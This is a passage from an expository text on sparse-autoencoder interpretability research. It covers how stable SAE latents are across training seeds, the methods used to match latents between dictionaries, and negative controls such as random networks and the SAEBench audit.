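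Some tasks did not depend on these directions. After a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in both tasks, so a researcher who had only observed its activity would have assumed that the model used it for both.

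Ablation gave similar results. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on problems with an unspoken step fell to near zero, but multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results.

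The swaps fail often enough to show that the directions are an incomplete description. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital or language. The expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there along directions that don't match the words for them. The failed swaps can't show which.

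## Whether the same features appear again

An intervention tests one latent from one dictionary. An SAE's weights start at random values set by a seed, and training from a different seed can produce a different dictionary for the same activations. The network being studied stays the same, so a latent that corresponds to something in it should usually appear in another run too, provided the dictionary has enough latents. A latent that appears in only one run may be an accident of the random starting weights.

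### Matching latents between dictionaries

Each dictionary lists its latents in an arbitrary order, so researchers first have to match latents between dictionaries. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common rule treats two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so 0.7 is far above chance. The rule is still loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 only 49% (0.7²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

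Researchers can match each latent to its nearest counterpart, or they can require a one-to-one assignment. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one dictionary have these cosines with B1 and B2 in another:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Under the nearest-match rule, A1 and A2 both match B1, and both count as shared. A one-to-one assignment chooses the pairing with the highest total. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 1.20, while the opposite pairing gives 1.35, so A1 has to match B2 and only A2 counts as shared. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possibility.

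### Estimates from 30% to 75%

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched latents one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the smaller model Pythia-160M.

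In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure after training 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

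Both percentages measure the share of one dictionary's latents that have a counterpart in another, but the studies differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose, largest model | Gerasimov and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Weights compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
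| Matching | One-to-one | Nearest |
| Latents with a counterpart | 30% | 75% |

Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when they changed only the number of latents, by adding more. The model may matter too. Overlap was much lower on Llama than on smaller models even when the dictionaries were equally large relative to the layer, though the Llama dictionary was still larger in absolute terms. The choice of site is a less convincing explanation. Feedforward latents overlapped more than residual-stream latents on GPT-2, which would narrow the gap, and did not overlap more on Pythia.

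One-to-one matching makes little difference. Both teams tried both rules, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched latents were about 98% the same. Requiring the encoders to match as well can make a much larger difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of latents had a counterpart in another run when compared by decoder direction alone, but fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's full definition.

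### Latents that rarely reappear

The latents that reappear contribute most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

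According to their automatic descriptions, unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or to grammatical categories such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

Some latents with no counterpart in another SAE still have good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on detection, although the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some patterns that another run would have found.

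Two runs may also cover the same region of activation space with different directions, just as rotated latent variables can fit the same covariances. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE. These dimensions accounted for the unstable directions of other SAEs nearly as well as those SAEs' own main dimensions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

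An experiment with artificial data reproduced the effect. It placed 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane, and each activation vector was a sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 features outside the plane in nearly every run. They also found the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it from run to run, so latents for those 20 features reappeared only about 25% of the time.

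In GPT-2, however, the corresponding region is much larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable latents occupy 59–65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably even if unrelated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two planes would be. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

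### Training length and crowded directions

Some latents fail to reappear because training stopped too early. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M with three different seeds. They called a latent stable if both other runs contained a match, and unstable if neither did. Among latents classified as one or the other, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

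Longer training does not remove all of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces agreement. Lim and colleagues found that, after a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable with *k* = 64, 56% with *k* = 128 and only 3% with *k* = 256. Most latents with *k* = 256 were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

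The details of training can change these figures greatly, so a single percentage depends on the training procedure as much as on the model. Jedryszek and Crook also trained Top-k SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M, but with twice as many latents and a different training recipe. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder counterpart above 0.7.

Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had the more crowded direction 82% of the time. Activation frequency ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and a combination of six measures did so 87% of the time.

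They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to give an SAE more freedom to choose different directions. A latent in a crowded region might also match an unrelated neighbour by chance, so they compared the latents' activity on the same text. The activation strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The crowded latents therefore seem to have genuine counterparts.

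This result makes it less likely that latents in crowded regions are interchangeable. It does not refute Gerasimov and colleagues' account, because many directions can lie in the same subspace without any two being close together. All three teams that measured seed dependence this way (Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues) gave their SAEs the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so agreement might be lower if the data order varied along with the seed.

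### Splitting and stitching

Feature splitting also causes latents to differ between dictionaries of different sizes. For example, the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues examined correspond to a single latent in a smaller dictionary. If larger dictionaries only subdivided the latents of smaller ones, a researcher could choose a size based on the level of detail needed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of atomic units, meaning units with no smaller parts. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. In their first method, stitching, they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

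Suppose a small SAE for the three-neuron layer has only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it reconstructs (3, 4, 2) as (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Inserting a latent from a larger SAE with direction (0, 0, 1) at strength 2 removes the error, so it adds missing information. Inserting a second copy of the original latent at strength 5 instead gives (6, 8, 0) and raises the error to 29. The small SAE already had that information, so the larger SAE's latent should replace the old one rather than be added alongside it.

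Leask and colleagues could not test every combination, so they first sorted the latents by cosine similarity. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error when added to it. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 of these compared with the 768-latent one. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger SAE's by only 0.29. Smaller dictionaries therefore leave out some information completely, as well as representing some too broadly.

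Larger SAEs also combine latents. Some of their latents resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as a latent for red squares would resemble separate latents for red and for squares. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

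The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into parts that included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

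These decompositions show that the decoder directions of many latents are not atomic, but the parts only approximate those directions. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the unexplained 45%. Similar directions also share a component whether or not the network uses that component separately. The decomposition therefore does not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since no size they tried produced a complete set of atomic latents.

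### Whether matched latents have the same effects

Two latents can have nearly the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement in both direction and activation for Top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M. The matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. With 40 latents active in each SAE, that is about 23 in common.

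Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match from another run. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into vectors describing its parts. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on 4,000 images, sampled 128 latents from each and paired every sampled latent with its match in the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li ablated the two latents of each pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's final output:

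error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here *δ* is the change from ablating the first latent, *δ′* is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over 500 images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. If the match's effect is in the same direction but half as large, the error is 0.5² = 0.25, so the pair just passes. If the two effects are equally large but perpendicular, the error is 2.

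| Setting | Latents per SAE | Average active per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both its encoder weights and its decoder directions. But close directions were not enough to pass, since 208 of the 512 close pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. The settings also differ in how many latents are active per token, so these results do not show that later layers are inherently more stable.

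Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When the second SAE had random decoder directions that training could not change, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Li also shuffled the matches among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed, though Li added this control after seeing the main results. A third control used SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of its 5,120 pairs passed.

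A formula for the error at the edited layer shows why similar directions are not enough:

error at the layer = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, *c* is the cosine between the two directions, *ρ* is the cosine between their strengths across all tokens, and *r* is the matched latent's overall strength divided by the first latent's. Suppose *c* is 0.95 and the two latents have equal overall strength. If *ρ* is also 0.95, the error is about 0.20 and the pair passes. If *ρ* is 0.7, the error is 0.67 and the pair fails, even though the directions have not changed.

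Applying the same limit of 0.25 at the edited layer predicted the result at the final output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Passing therefore mostly means that the two latents add nearly the same vectors to the same tokens. Later layers can still introduce a difference. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and this disagreement persisted on new images. Because the error is relative to the size of the first latent's effect, a pair can also pass when neither latent matters much to the encoder.

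Li also tested whether matches could have failed because of splitting, where the two SAEs divide up the same activity differently. Li ablated a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, rather than one matching latent, with weights chosen to imitate the first latent. Among pairs without close directions, this produced at most 11 passes in any setting. So splitting that a fixed weighted sum could undo does not explain most of these failures. The second SAE could still span the same subspace, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions and not the inputs on which latents are active.

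Li wanted to know whether latents that pass also keep their names. Li named a latent after an object category if at least half of its activity fell on objects of that category in two separate sets of images. Only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 sampled latents got names in the three settings. Among pairs in which both latents had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. Li concludes that too few latents had names to answer the question. The failed pairs do show that two latents can have the same name but different effects.

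### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

Using a different kind of SAE can increase agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents, including a hierarchical Top-k SAE, which trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| SAE | Average active per token | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
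|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE had the worst reconstruction. Earlier studies used the older ReLU design with smaller dictionaries, which helps explain why they found that more than 90% of latents were shared between runs on GPT-2.

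Nelson and colleagues tried allowing negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two that point in opposite directions. On Pythia-160M, this raised the overlap between sets of active latents from 40% to 63%, but on DINOv2 it made almost no difference. When they also used a more powerful encoder and a penalty to keep active directions distinct, reconstruction improved on both models, but the overlap fell to 38% on Pythia-160M and 36% on DINOv2. On artificial data, the same design had recovered nearly the same active latents in every run.

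Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to Top-k SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met the strict definition of "shared" rose from under 2% to about 35%. In the setting they examined most closely, the penalty also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a smaller, more suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their SAEs with an ordinary one of that size.

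The penalty also appeared to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13%, but these figures include only latents with a valid description. Of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, 115 had none. Counting those as failures would lower the 13% to 8%.

Researchers can also select stable latents after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The descriptions of its latents scored slightly better, averaging 0.85 instead of 0.82. The method requires several training runs. Some latents also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

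A method for making features stable can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Li, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the stability of these SAEs to their starting values and to how researchers had measured it. In a similar case, Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all its SAEs started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the similarity that other researchers had found between latents in neighbouring layers.

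### Latents in different networks

Finding the same latent in separately trained networks is stronger evidence than finding it twice in one network, because such a latent cannot be a quirk of one set of weights. Bricken and colleagues had this kind of evidence from two small models. Lim and colleagues cite later work by Lan and colleagues (2024), who found similar structure in the SAE latents of different language models, especially in their middle layers. Son and colleagues (2025) reported shared representations in models of different sizes.

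It is less clear that individual directions correspond from one network to another. Li cites a 2016 study of image networks by Yixuan Li and colleagues, in which some neurons had a single counterpart in another network but others corresponded only as groups. Some newer methods cannot settle the question because they make latents correspond across models by design. For example, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on several vision models together.

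A broader version of the claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Lim and colleagues report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence with better calibrated measures and found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but that networks still placed the same inputs close to one another. Two networks could do this without having the same features.

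### Agreement and shared bias

Changing the seed tests whether a feature depends on the random start, but it doesn't test the assumptions built into the method, so repeated runs can all contain the same error. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from sign. In the earlier example of three ReLU neurons that together computed *x*², every run would miss the direction that the next layer uses. If optimising for sparsity favours a latent for red squares, SAEs trained from many seeds may all learn it, even if the network uses colour and shape separately.

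Shared bias does not explain all of the agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable. Li's Gaussian control also shows that giving activations the same covariance is not enough to produce matching latents. The agreement must therefore depend partly on structure that a network learns in training. But some of that structure may come from patterns in the training data that later layers do not use, and two networks trained on similar data could both contain it.

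A stronger test would change the method as well as the seed. If SAEs with different sparsity rules, trained on data in different orders, learned the same latent, fewer shared assumptions could explain the agreement. Even then, two latents that are active on the same tokens may not play the same causal role, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge about their own matched latents.

A latent may be real even if it does not reappear in another SAE. If a network has 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE has room for 30,000, two SAEs that learned random selections of them would share only about 30% of their latents, even though every latent was real. Nelson and colleagues argue that two runs that propose different mechanisms cannot both be correct, but two incomplete lists of features can both be correct.

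The simplest version of this explanation does not fit the data. In the Pythia-160M experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much easier to find than others. The hard-to-find ones could be rare but real features or arbitrary directions that help with reconstruction, and counting how often they reappear cannot distinguish the two.

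## Controls with known answers

A good description, a successful edit or a match in another training run is evidence for a feature only if a latent that corresponds to nothing would usually fail the same test. Researchers check this with controls, which are test cases with known answers. For a positive control, they build artificial activation vectors from known features and check whether an SAE finds those features. For a negative control, they apply the method where there is nothing learned to find, such as a network with random weights or a dictionary of random directions. If the negative control scores as well as the real case, a high score is not evidence of learned features.

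### Recovering planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds. For the positive control, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as a sum:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here *fᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *bᵢ* is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, which were the right settings for this data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest latent direction was above 0.8.

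When all the features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features: JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of on each input) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that Top-k succeeded because its strict limit on every input leaves training less room to settle on a different solution.

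Some latents in real dictionaries are far more common than others, so in a second test the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 vectors to about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the large difference in how many features the SAEs recovered. If each recovered feature had one latent, more than 90% of the latents in the other three SAEs matched no feature.

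The SAEs found mostly the most common features, which partly explains how they could miss so many and still reconstruct well. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so missing the rest reduces accuracy only slightly. But this can't explain the first test, where every feature was equally common.

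Crowding makes both tests difficult. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 cause false readings of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 on each inactive feature. About 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, twice the number of active features. An encoder that only projected activations onto the true directions would often choose the wrong latents.

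SAEs do much better on less crowded data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, followed a 2022 study by Sharkey and colleagues in using 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once. By the same calculation, false readings in this data are only about 0.14. SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, provided they had enough latents and the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Nobody knows how crowded the features in a real layer are, so neither result shows what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers.

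Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations in which features are correlated, as they are in text. For each true feature, they found the highest cosine with any latent, and then averaged over features. With the limit set at 20 active latents, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
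| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

Here, explained variance ranked the four SAEs correctly, but it was a poor measure of how much any one SAE had recovered. An SAE could explain 80% of the variance even when most of its directions were far from the true ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they cannot count how many an SAE has recovered. Korznikov and colleagues instead froze part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest. They reasoned that if the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these restricted versions.

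Three control sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differed in what training could change. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second let training change these directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. All the SAEs had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, and were trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens.

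The best restricted version scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK SAEs. Probing accuracy is how well the single most informative latent classifies texts by a concept such as language or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
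| Directions near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal-editing test copies the strengths of selected latents from one word, such as "Tokyo", to another, such as "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The headline comparison uses the best restricted version on each test, which scored 0.69 against the fully trained SAE's 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single restricted version matched the fully trained SAE on every test. The probing gap grew when the classifier could use five latents, to 0.80 against 0.85. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and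 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may be real but too small to detect.

The versions are also less random than they may sound. Suppose a latent starts along a random direction *r*, and a real feature lies along a perpendicular direction *f*. Training can move the latent to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, which has a cosine of 0.8 with *r* and 0.6 with *f*. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latent is far more aligned with *f* than chance would produce. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 79% to 69% and the causal-editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

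The encoder matters even more for interpretability, because a description covers when a latent is active, which depends entirely on the encoder. An SAE with random decoder directions can still learn an encoder that responds to dates or measurements. The version with random encoder weights is therefore the fairer control for the interpretability score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot of describable latents for an encoder that learned only its thresholds.

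Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good probing scores partly to the dictionary's size, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Causal editing allows a similar search through the dictionary, because researchers train the selection of latents to transfer.

The causal-editing score also has a high floor in some settings. It averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with random directions had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The test therefore barely works on that model, and the similar scores are not evidence that random directions edit facts well.

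### Networks with random weights

Another negative control keeps the SAE's training unchanged and randomises the network it is trained on. Heap and colleagues trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. One of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a stricter control, they replaced the trained model's input with fresh random noise at every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

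A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, and the descriptions were tested on marked snippets. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart on the smallest models. Reconstruction scores for SAEs on the randomised networks were also closer to those for the trained network than to those for the noise control.

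The examples that activate the latents suggest why the descriptions scored well. One latent from an untrained network was active on "trainers", meaning both people and shoes. One from a randomised network was active on "Stark" in Tony Stark, Starkville and the name of a lighting company, and another on "Christian" in both Hans Christian Andersen and "Christian leaders". A network with random weights still receives a consistent vector for each token, so an SAE can easily learn a latent that responds to one token wherever it appears. Such a latent is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

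Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If *pⱼ* is the share of its activity that falls on token *j* in its strongest examples, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy was generally lower for the randomised networks than for the trained one. It rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but not in the randomised networks.

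The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. The informative cases are latents that are active on many different tokens and still have an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found such latents in the trained network, including one that was active on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. In the randomised networks, descriptions generally became less accurate as a latent's activity spread over more tokens.

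### What a random network preserves

One reply to this result is that a random network is not an empty control, because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of two feature directions, such as 5*d₁* + 2*d₂*, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* of random weights. The result is:

W(5d₁ + 2d₂) = 5(Wd₁) + 2(Wd₂)

The same two features are present at the same strengths, but along new directions. If language consists of sparse combinations of meaningful elements, an SAE could find those elements in a random network and describe them correctly. Its latents would be features of the data, and it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned them.

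Heap and colleagues found some support for this reply, but also for a less favourable explanation. They passed artificial data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs could describe the original data much more sparsely than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after the network had processed both. A random network may thus create some of the sparse structure that SAEs detect, even from noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

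The scoring procedure may also be partly responsible for the results. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the automatic description method partly explained them.

Earlier studies had found clearer effects of training. Bricken and colleagues reported that automatic interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in text tends to match concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not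 be sparse. The positions of the pieces also depend on the whole game so far, so a latent that detects a single move cannot represent them.

### The dead salmon

In the best-known negative control in neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Some locations in its brain appeared to respond. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of locations they tested. If someone tests 1,000 unresponsive locations at the usual 5% level, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

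In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from BERT, an older language model, with random weights. For each of 300 sentences from film reviews, they averaged each layer's activation vectors over the tokens. Several principal components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance.

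Testing many components will produce some false correlations, as with the salmon. But the dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, while a random network's activations depend on the words in the review, so a classifier may correctly detect that "awful" was in the input. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove that result, because the information is present in the activations.

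Méloux and colleagues instead compare the trained network with randomised copies of it. They apply the same method to *B* random networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. The researchers tried this on three kinds of information:

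| What the classifier predicts | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Final layers significantly better |

Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on the reviews, but not significantly better than random networks. Some other findings survived the same comparison, so it is not too strict for any finding to pass. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

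Interventions have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. They argue that such false findings all arise because the available evidence often fits several incompatible explanations.

### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used both kinds of control to examine SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. For a negative control, Chanin damaged a public Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong vector. The other had random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to keep the average number of active latents the same.

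| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious cue | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Separating related classes | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability because these tests depend only on when latents are active. They therefore provide no evidence about a latent's direction, which researchers use to steer models. This also helps explain Korznikov and colleagues' results, since two of their three versions had fully trained encoders.

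The fully random SAE scored lower than the original on every test, so the benchmarks can detect the complete absence of learning. But its probing accuracy was still 0.744. The original SAE's accuracy was 0.358 higher than guessing, but only 0.114 higher than the random SAE's.

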